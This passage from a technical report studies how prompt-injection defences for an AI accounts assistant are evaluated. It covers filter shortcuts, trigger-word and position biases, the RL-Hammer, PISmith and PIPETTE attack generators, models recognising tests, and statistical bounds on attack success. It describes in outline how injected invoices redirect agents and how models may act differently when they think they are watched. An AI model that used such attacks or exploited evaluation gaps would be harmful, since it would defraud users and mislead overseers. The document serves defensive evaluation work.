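The first claim still matters for a safety-critical runtime. The calculation assumes that the attacker wants a profit, but a former employee with a grudge might spend months on one firm, and a single irreversible transfer may be more than the firm can afford.

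### What filters still stop

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, as one part of a larger defence. The GPT-4o-mini results support this for DataFilter, ProtectAI and PIGuard, which each cut the fixed attack's ASR by more than three quarters, but not for PromptGuard, which barely changed it. An attacker who sends a copied attack text to thousands of firms would fail against most agents protected by one of the first three filters.

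Those three also reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate, from 52.4% to between 15.4% and 33.4%. Adding more filters would not obviously stop the remaining attacks, since Nasr and colleagues still got past combinations of filters.

The choice of filter changes once the agent's ability to complete its tasks is also considered. DataFilter has the worst score of the three against both attacks, but the agent still completes 64.9% of its tasks with it, nearly as many as with no filter. With PIGuard, the agent completes 43.9%. A firm that chose by the fixed-attack score alone would pick PIGuard and lose about a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete, and an attacker who made six revisions would still succeed 28% of the time.

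The same filter can be even less worthwhile with a stronger model. With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced that to zero but cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the adaptive attacker still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

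## How does a defence come to fit the test instead of the threat?

The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in one set of tests but let through a theft written as an ordinary billing notice. This is overfitting, which can happen without anyone cheating. An overfitted defence does well on the tested attacks by relying on features that don't carry over to untested ones. It can pick up these features from its training datasets, or from training attacks that are mostly copies of each other. Developers can make the problem worse by choosing the version with the best test score, and test attacks can leak into the training data. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. There is good evidence that datasets contain features that identify attacks but don't carry over, and less evidence on how much the other mechanisms matter for any particular defence.

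### Clues in the data

A detector of malicious prompts learns from labelled examples, which researchers usually gather from several public datasets. Many of these datasets contain only harmless or only malicious examples. For instance, a collection of emails from the energy company Enron is entirely harmless, while a collection of jailbreaks may be entirely malicious. A detector can therefore score well by identifying which dataset a text came from, without learning much about attacks.

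Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates test results, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts. The study's detectors compute a suspicion score from a language model's internal activations as it processes a text. In ordinary cross-validation, the pooled texts are split into five parts, and the detector is trained on four and tested on the fifth, until each part has served once as the test set. Every dataset therefore supplies texts for both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the detector is trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, and this is repeated for each dataset.

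Fomin scored both tests by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the detector misranked about 0.4% of malicious-harmless pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second. The gap was wider for the small model Qwen-3.5-2B, whose AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

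Six of the datasets have an official test portion that nobody trains on, but this did not help because each portion resembles the rest of its dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test portion | Accuracy when the whole dataset is unseen |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
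| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row matters most to an accounts office. All the Enron emails are harmless, and the detector raised false alarms on under 1% of them when it had trained on similar emails and on about 17% when it hadn't. The two columns use somewhat different samples, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A firm that installed this filter because of the first figure could lose about one genuine email in six.

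To check that datasets are easy to tell apart, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time. It worked from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, ideally with one concept each. The same features make it possible to see which parts of an attack detector depend on a particular dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a detector trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

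rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Retention near 1 means that a feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, while retention near or below zero means that it was useful only because of one dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts. One of them seemed to separate attacks from harmless text well but kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of shortcuts from 14% to 56%.

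Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not blame the shortcuts for the fall in AUC. Seven standard remedies recovered at most 0.7 points of accuracy. Part of the gap may also arise simply because an unseen dataset can contain a kind of attack that the others lack. Whatever the cause, a test drawn from the same sources as the training data greatly overstated performance.

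Network security had a similar problem in 1999. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and added attacks for research groups to detect. It didn't use real traffic because that contains private emails and passwords. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, found that the "time to live", a counter that stops packets from circulating forever, was one lower in many hostile packets than in ordinary traffic. They believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines.

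Mahoney and Chan then built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte of each packet that opened a connection, and raised an alarm if the training traffic never contained that value. The best version, which checked the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The best four of the 18 systems entered in 1999 had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, their detector caught no attacks.

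The simulated training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. An unfamiliar address was therefore strong evidence of an attack in the simulation, whereas a real web server has new visitors all day. The building firm's test mailbox could easily have the same fault. If all the genuine emails come from known suppliers and all the attacks from new senders, a filter that blocks every new sender will get a perfect score, but in real use it will also block the first invoice from every new supplier.

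### Trigger words and suspicious positions

Other shortcuts can be seen without looking inside a model. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences react to a text's position in the prompt, its vocabulary or its subject. They tried to vary one feature at a time and used only harmless prompts, so every refusal was a mistake. They tested five separate filters and two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune a model on examples of attacks.

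For the position test, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. These are the refusal rates for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects:

| Model | Defence | Refuses the first question | Refuses the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
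| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the attack often comes late in the prompt, after legitimate text. A model can then reduce its training error by treating whatever comes last as suspect. One could object that these defences are meant to make a model ignore extra instructions in data, and that a second question resembles such an instruction. How the prompt separates instructions from data therefore matters a great deal. But a bookkeeper who asks for two things in one message needs both done, and a benchmark that contains only single requests would not reveal the problem.

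The vocabulary test used 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". The researchers then removed those words and repeated the test.

| Filter | Refuses ordinary harmless prompts | Refuses prompts with trigger words | Refuses them with the words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
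| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the ordinary prompts in the first column are different texts. Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAI's refusals by 30 points, so it reacts to vocabulary. LakeraGuard's fell by only 11 points, so something else about these prompts must also have triggered it. StruQ and SecAlign reacted much less, refusing at most 15.9% of the prompts with trigger words, and SecAlign on Mistral refused none.

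The evidence that defences overfit to subject matter is weaker. Average accuracy on academic questions fell after fine-tuning, from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign, and Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to subjects missing from the defence's training data. However, most of these averages match the results from the two-question prompts, so they include the effect of position. On the first MMLU question alone, accuracy still fell by 8 to 16 points after fine-tuning, but without a comparison on familiar subjects, it isn't clear that the subject was the reason.

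Developers can also create this kind of shortcut on purpose. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that some may train a system to recognise the form of a jailbreak and reject any prompt in that form, even a harmless one. The benchmark submits each prompt first plainly and then in jailbreak form, to show how much the form changes the result. To expose this shortcut, a tester also has to put harmless requests in jailbreak form and count the refusals.

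### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often harden an agent by collecting attacks that work against it and training it to resist them. In their work on PIPETTE, a system for finding attacks and training agents on them, He and colleagues tested the assumption that a larger collection produces a stronger defence.

The researchers began with two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model to write prompt injections and rewards it when one succeeds. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, then tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. One was fixed, and the other two could revise their text over about 250 attempts per task. The worst-case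 attack success rate (ASR) is the highest of the three rates, measured over 40 tasks from AgentDojo.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table also includes the attacks collected by PIPETTE's own tool.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
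|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying examples | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models but produced a weaker defence in three of the four rows. In two of those three, the difference is only one or two tasks. The results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but are only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was larger still, with 8,299 attacks, and produced the best defence.

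He et al. think the important difference is variety. Once an attack tool finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning its reward by reusing that strategy on task after task. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to prevent repetition, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool met its variety target by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

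PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. The procedure has several steps:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. A program turns the descriptions into vectors and finds a small set of basic strategies that, in combination, can reproduce them. This set is the strategy dictionary.
3. When the tool writes a new attack, a grading model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the strategies in the dictionary explain it. Rescaling the rating to run from 0 to 1 gives the explainability score, ES.
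4. The tool receives an extra reward for novelty.
5. At regular intervals, the program rebuilds the dictionary to include the new strategies while keeping the old ones.

The extra reward is

r = Φ × (1 − ES)

where Φ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A reworded version of a known attack has an ES near 1 and earns almost nothing. Nonsense text may be new, but it earns nothing either because it doesn't work. Keeping the old strategies in the dictionary stops the tool from earning the reward again by returning to them.

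If repetition is the problem, RL-Hammer's dictionary should soon stop getting better at explaining unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, its average ES levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports the repetition explanation, but PIPETTE's tool trains on ES, nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the unfamiliar attacks all came from one family. The three collections also differ in size and sampling, so the experiment doesn't isolate variety as the cause.

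The complete system also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded 0.48% of the time on average, and the agent completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. When the attacker could revise its text, attacks succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks across three models. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The rates therefore don't estimate how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary task. The attacker was also a small model, with 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

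### Picking the best of twenty

A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on a single attack. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a filter for the accounts assistant, with different prompts and thresholds. With each version, 10% of attacks succeed in the long run. The company runs each version against 100 attacks and publishes the best result.

The number of successful attacks will vary by chance from version to version. If F(k) is the probability that one version lets through at most k attacks, and the versions' results are independent, then

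P(best version lets through at most k) = 1 − (1 − F(k))²⁰

For k = 5, F is about 0.058, which makes the probability about 69%. On average, the best version will show an ASR of just under 5%, and the most likely results are 4% and 5%. The company can truthfully report that it tested the filter and measured that rate, but the same filter would let through about ten of 100 new attacks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on people's votes, and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Making one change after another and keeping whatever improves the score has a similar effect. *The Ladder* (2015), which analyses machine-learning competitions, explains that scores on a public leaderboard may become biased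 once people use them to choose their next submission.

The bias is smaller when the test has more attacks. With 1,000 attacks instead of 100, the best of the 20 filters would show an ASR of about 8%. The bias is also smaller if all the filters fail on the same attacks, because their scores then differ less by chance.

### Why reused tests did little harm elsewhere

Selection is not always a serious problem. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of the most popular benchmarks in machine learning, the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after nearly ten years of intense use. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Each point a model gained on the old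 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had merely been fitting the old images, the later models' advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set and a private part decides the winner. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically had a small effect, for example less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that public and private scores generally move together.

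Tuning to a public test usually does limited damage, but there are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on particle-physics data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team was first on the public leaderboard but finished eighth, still a good result among nearly 2,000 participants. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that the damage is usually limited partly because competing models make many of the same mistakes. Trying many of them is therefore less likely to produce a high score by luck than the number of attempts would imply.

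These findings are good reason not to blame every failed defence on repeated use of a benchmark. They don't carry over fully to security, though, and Recht and colleagues provide a useful way to see why. They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set, S, and the new one, S′, into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here L is the error rate, and D and D′ are the populations from which the old and new test sets come. The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, is the effect of fitting the examples in the old test. The second, the distribution gap, is the effect of the change in population, and the third is sampling error. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to the distribution gap, because the new images were slightly harder.

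On Kaggle, the public and private examples usually come from the same population, so there is almost no distribution gap. In security, the attacker chooses D′, the distribution the defence faces. Slightly harder images lowered the accuracy of ImageNet models by 11 percentage points or more even though nobody was trying to fool them, and an attacker will look for the inputs on which the defence does worst. A filter that misses one kind of attack in a hundred has an excellent average, but an attacker who discovers that kind will use it every time.

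Attack benchmarks also resemble the competitions where overfitting did appear. Roelofs and colleagues found that these competitions usually had public and private test data that differed in composition, or very small test sets. One had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. AgentDojo's hundreds of cases similarly come from only a few attacker goals.

Even the ranking may not survive, as when PIGuard and ProtectAI's filter changed places under *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

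### Test attacks in the training data

Public attacks can also end up in a defence's training data. Once a dataset is online, a developer may train the defence on it directly, or it may be in the web text used to pretrain the model on which the defence is built. *Gate AI* (2026) says several popular prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of modern detectors built on such models. Three of the datasets it names also appear to be in Fomin's collection. Leaving a dataset out of a detector's training therefore can't guarantee that the underlying model wasn't trained on it.

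It is much harder to measure how far this inflates a score. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set it had never seen. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a score of zero means that the detector caught nothing. The paper treats this drop as evidence of memorisation, but much of it may come from testing the tool on a job it wasn't built for. ProtectAI built the detector to catch prompt injection, while JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, many of them harmful. In Fomin's tests, the same detector also caught none of the plain harmful requests.

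*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects training-data contamination, but the new prompts may also be harder, since many present a harmful request as research or ordinary business. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the same prompts, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. However, a guardrail can also show a small loss because it did less well on the public prompts to begin with.

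To separate the two causes, a tester would need new attacks as difficult as the public ones, ideally written by the same people in the same way. Without them, a fall in accuracy is still a reason for a firm not to rely on the public score, even if nobody knows how much of the fall is due to leaked answers.

### When the model recognises the test

All these mechanisms can operate even in a simple filter. A capable language model may also detect that the situation looks like a test and behave differently. If the accounts assistant is given a bank with three customers and a mailbox with five neatly written emails, it may treat a planted instruction more cautiously than it would in a real office.

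Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and agent runs came from an evaluation, as 413 did, or from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, with an AUC above 0.7.

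Some of this ability may come from the same sort of clue as in Fomin's datasets. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in the models' answers about real-use records depended on which model had written the record, which should have made no difference. Records written by Claude models generally looked more like real use to every judge. The researchers partly corrected for this in the final scores.

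A model that can spot tests when asked may not suspect one unprompted, or behave differently if it does. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability, though it cites experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds of suspicion have different effects, so a developer can learn little about a model's behaviour by counting how often it mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, similarly argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness the tester measured.

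A benchmark could understate the risk if a model resists an attack because it thinks someone is watching, or exaggerate it if a model carries out a transfer because it thinks the money isn't real.

For the building firm, this uncertainty applies to the assistant's trained behaviour and to any guardrail that is a language model. It doesn't apply to the rule that checks an account number against the supplier database, because that rule makes the same comparison whether the bank is real or simulated.

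## How much confidence does a pass justify?

Suppose the building firm's accounts assistant faces 600 attacks and never pays the fraudster. If those attacks are independent and a fair sample of what the firm will face, the true attack success rate (ASR) is probably below 0.5%. If they are variations on 20 templates, the same result only rules out rates above about 8%. Both limits assume an attacker who picks attacks much as the benchmark's builder did, but a real fraudster may choose differently.

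### No successes in 600 trials

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a true ASR of 1% would pass a 600-attack test about 0.2% of the time, and one with an ASR of 0.5% about 5% of the time. A pass is therefore strong evidence against an ASR of 1% or more. But a system with an ASR of 0.1% would pass 55% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that a system is perfect rather than one with that rate.

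The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 trials it gives 0.5%. The "95%" means that a system with an ASR above 0.5% would let through at least one of the 600 attacks at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this assistant has a 95% chance of being below that rate.

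Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In a benchmark, that thoroughness depends on how many of the real thefts the judge detects. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so a judge that misses half doubles the bound to 1%. The bound also holds only if the firm did not pick this version of the assistant for its good score on the same 600 attacks.

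Many published tests are much smaller. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining defences against indirect prompt injection, notes that zero successes in 40 runs leaves an upper bound of 8.8% on the attack success rate. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, a policy gate allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 1.58%. Both papers use the Wilson interval, which gives slightly higher upper bounds than 3/n. A fixed list of permitted actions allowed unsafe ones in 5% of the same scenarios, with a 95% interval from 2.88% to 8.53%. The test was large enough to show that the gate worked better than the list, but not that the gate never fails.

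A high bound may mean only that the test was small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more frequent than it is.

If one of the 600 attacks succeeds, the bound rises only from 0.5% to about 0.8%. For a safety-critical system, that success matters more than the change in the bound because it proves that a working attack exists.

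### Six hundred cases from twenty templates

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the builder wrote 20 attack templates and filled each with 30 combinations of supplier and sum. If the assistant resists one version of a template, it will probably resist the other 29, so those 29 add little information.

Statisticians describe this similarity by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a template are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m cases per template,

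design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials. For 30 cases per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 600 cases then carry about as much information as 39 independent ones.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective trials | Upper bound on ASR (3/n) |
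|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 154 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 62 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 39 | 8% |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 15% |

Adding more cases from the same templates hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 600 cases to 6,000 raises the effective number only from 39 to 40. Spreading the original 600 over 300 templates, with two cases each, raises the effective number to 400 and lowers the bound to 0.75%.

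A clean test can't reveal the correlation, because every result is the same. The builder has to estimate it from a test in which some attacks succeeded, for instance by running the same cases with the filters and permissions switched off. The correlation may differ with the defences on, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect in ordinary benchmarks, where several questions often share a passage of text. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error, a common measure of a score's uncertainty, 3.05 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, so the questions provide as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. If every passage had the same number of questions, this would imply a correlation of just over 0.5 between scores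 on questions about the same passage. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the standard error grew by only 10%.

These are reading tests, and attacks may be more or less alike than questions about the same passage. Running the same attack several times also creates a cluster, even if the model's answers vary. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates standard errors that account for clustering.

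### From one attempt to five hundred

The earlier calculation for a fraudster who sends twenty emails works for any number of independent attempts. With k attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one successful attack is 39% over 100 attempts and 92% over 500. The firm's clean result on 600 attacks therefore doesn't rule out a 39% chance of theft within 100 emails. The 0.5% rate is at the pessimistic end of what the result allows, but the clustered bound of 8% is far worse. At that rate, the chance of theft is 57% within ten emails.

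The firm can work out how many trials it needs from the risk it will accept. To keep the chance of any theft in 100 attempts below 1%, the theft rate per attempt has to be no more than about 0.01%. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 independent trials with no thefts.

Attackers in the competitions showed no sign of running out of ideas quickly. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts.

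### One average, very different risks

The formula for repeated attempts uses a single rate, but some scenarios are usually much easier to attack than others. Here are three ways for 100 scenarios to have an average ASR of 1%:

| Success rate per attempt | Scenarios broken after 100 attempts on each | Success on the first attempt at the weakest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 63% | 1% |
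| 10% in ten scenarios, 0% in the rest | 10% | 10% |
| 100% in one scenario, 0% in the rest | 1% | 100% |

The system in the last row has the fewest broken scenarios, but it is the worst one to own if the fraudster knows its weakness. For example, it might pay any invoice that the finance director appears to have forwarded. Such a weakness is at least easy to find if the benchmark includes that scenario.

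A clean test also shows much less about each scenario than about the average. If the firm spreads its 600 runs over 100 scenarios, each gets six. Even with no successes, the 95% upper bound for any one scenario is 39%. (With so few runs, the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied how this unevenness affects repeated jailbreak attempts, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the formula predicts. But averaged over all requests, success approached 100% much more slowly on most models, because attacks on a few requests rarely succeeded. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers eventually got it to answer every request, so no such group slowed the average.

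A tester who has made 100 attempts per scenario may want to know what 1,000 would achieve. The obvious method is to put each scenario's observed rate into the formula, but this treats a scenario with no successes in 100 attempts as permanently safe. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a curve, called a beta distribution, to the spread of success rates. One version of their forecast from n attempts to a larger number N is

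ASR after N = 1 − (1 − ASR after n) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. The more scenarios there are in which attacks almost never work, the smaller α is and the more slowly ASR grows. If 40% of scenarios are broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, for example, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 70%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of jailbreak method, model and judge. Forecasts based on 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points at 1,000 attempts, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found that the best attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters in the prompt worked less often than a trained attack tool on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth.

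The method works only if some attacks succeed. If every attack in every scenario fails, the best-fitting curve puts every rate at zero and forecasts that no attack will ever succeed. The method is therefore useful for a system with a low ASR, but not for one that passed without a single successful attack.

### Attackers choose the worst case

Every calculation so far concerns attacks drawn in the same way as the test set. If p(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, the benchmark estimates the average of p(a) over the attacks its builder might have written, while a determined attacker looks for the largest p(a) among all the attacks they could send. A low average limits how common successful attacks can be. If it is at most 0.5%, at most one attack in 200 can always work. But the attacker needs only one of those, and the average sets no limit on kinds of attack that the builder would never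 have included.

Suppose the assistant's check on account numbers has a bug: when a supplier's name contains an accented letter, the database lookup returns an error, and the runtime treats the error as approval. If one test email in 1,000 contains such a name, 600 random tests have a 45% chance of including at least one. The tests can't find the bug if the builder used only unaccented names. A fraudster who discovers it can trigger it with every invoice by using a supplier name that contains an accent.

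*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who saw little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones because software can handle one input correctly and a nearly identical one disastrously. He contrasted this with a bridge, which responds continuously to load, so engineers can test a few critical points and predict how the whole bridge will behave.

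Böhme replies that modern statistical methods don't need continuity, and that typical programs don't resemble the contrived examples in which testing fails badly. The first point holds for inputs drawn at random, but the second is much less reassuring in security, where attackers look for the exceptions.

Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%, an increase that no correction for sample size or clustering would have predicted.

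### Estimating what testers haven't seen

Statisticians do have ways to estimate how much a sample has missed. One comes from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good were breaking German naval Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good-Turing estimate uses the things that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ f₁/n

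where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of observations. If a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. In an example from *STADS* (2018), a fuzzer ran an image-processing library on 63.6 million inputs over 12 hours without a crash. Each "species" was a path through the program's code, together with whether it ended in a crash. The fuzzer had taken 447 paths only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. Any newly discovered crash would count as a new species, so the estimated chance that the next input would cause one could be no higher than that. After another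 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

A tester could treat each distinct sequence of tool calls as a species for the accounts assistant. If 30 of the 600 attacked runs each follow a sequence that no other run follows, the next attack has about a 5% chance of producing a new sequence. This is a looser limit on theft than the 0.5% from the rule of three, but it shows that the tests are still uncovering new behaviour. Counting only thefts as species wouldn't work, because a test with no thefts would have no species seen once, and the estimate would be zero even after three runs.

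One run of a sequence is also weak evidence that the sequence is safe. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a system has met fewer than a chosen number of times, not just those it has never met.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) shows how the source changes what the formula estimates. If a fuzzer produced the sample, the result is the chance that the fuzzer will find something new, whereas a sample of faults reported by users gives the chance that the next user will meet a new fault. In a red-team benchmark, the builder produces the sample, so the estimate applies to the next attack that the builder would write.

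They call the estimate an upper bound because on average it is at least as high as the true probability, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate reached or exceeded the true figure only 53% of the time. A firm shouldn't treat it like the 95% bound from the rule of three.

Böhme similarly limits the estimate in security to faults that the test can recognise and the fuzzer can trigger, and to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. A benchmark that only plants text in emails therefore can't estimate the risk from a poisoned tool.

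The estimate is also wrong when the search adapts to earlier results. Modern fuzzers often keep inputs that reached new code and modify them, so their chance of finding a given fault rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in this case. An engineer who relied on those estimators might need to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Böhme and colleagues propose estimators that correct for this. An adaptive attacker on a language model also improves with earlier results, but the correction would have to suit that attacker's search.

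### Forecasting from near misses

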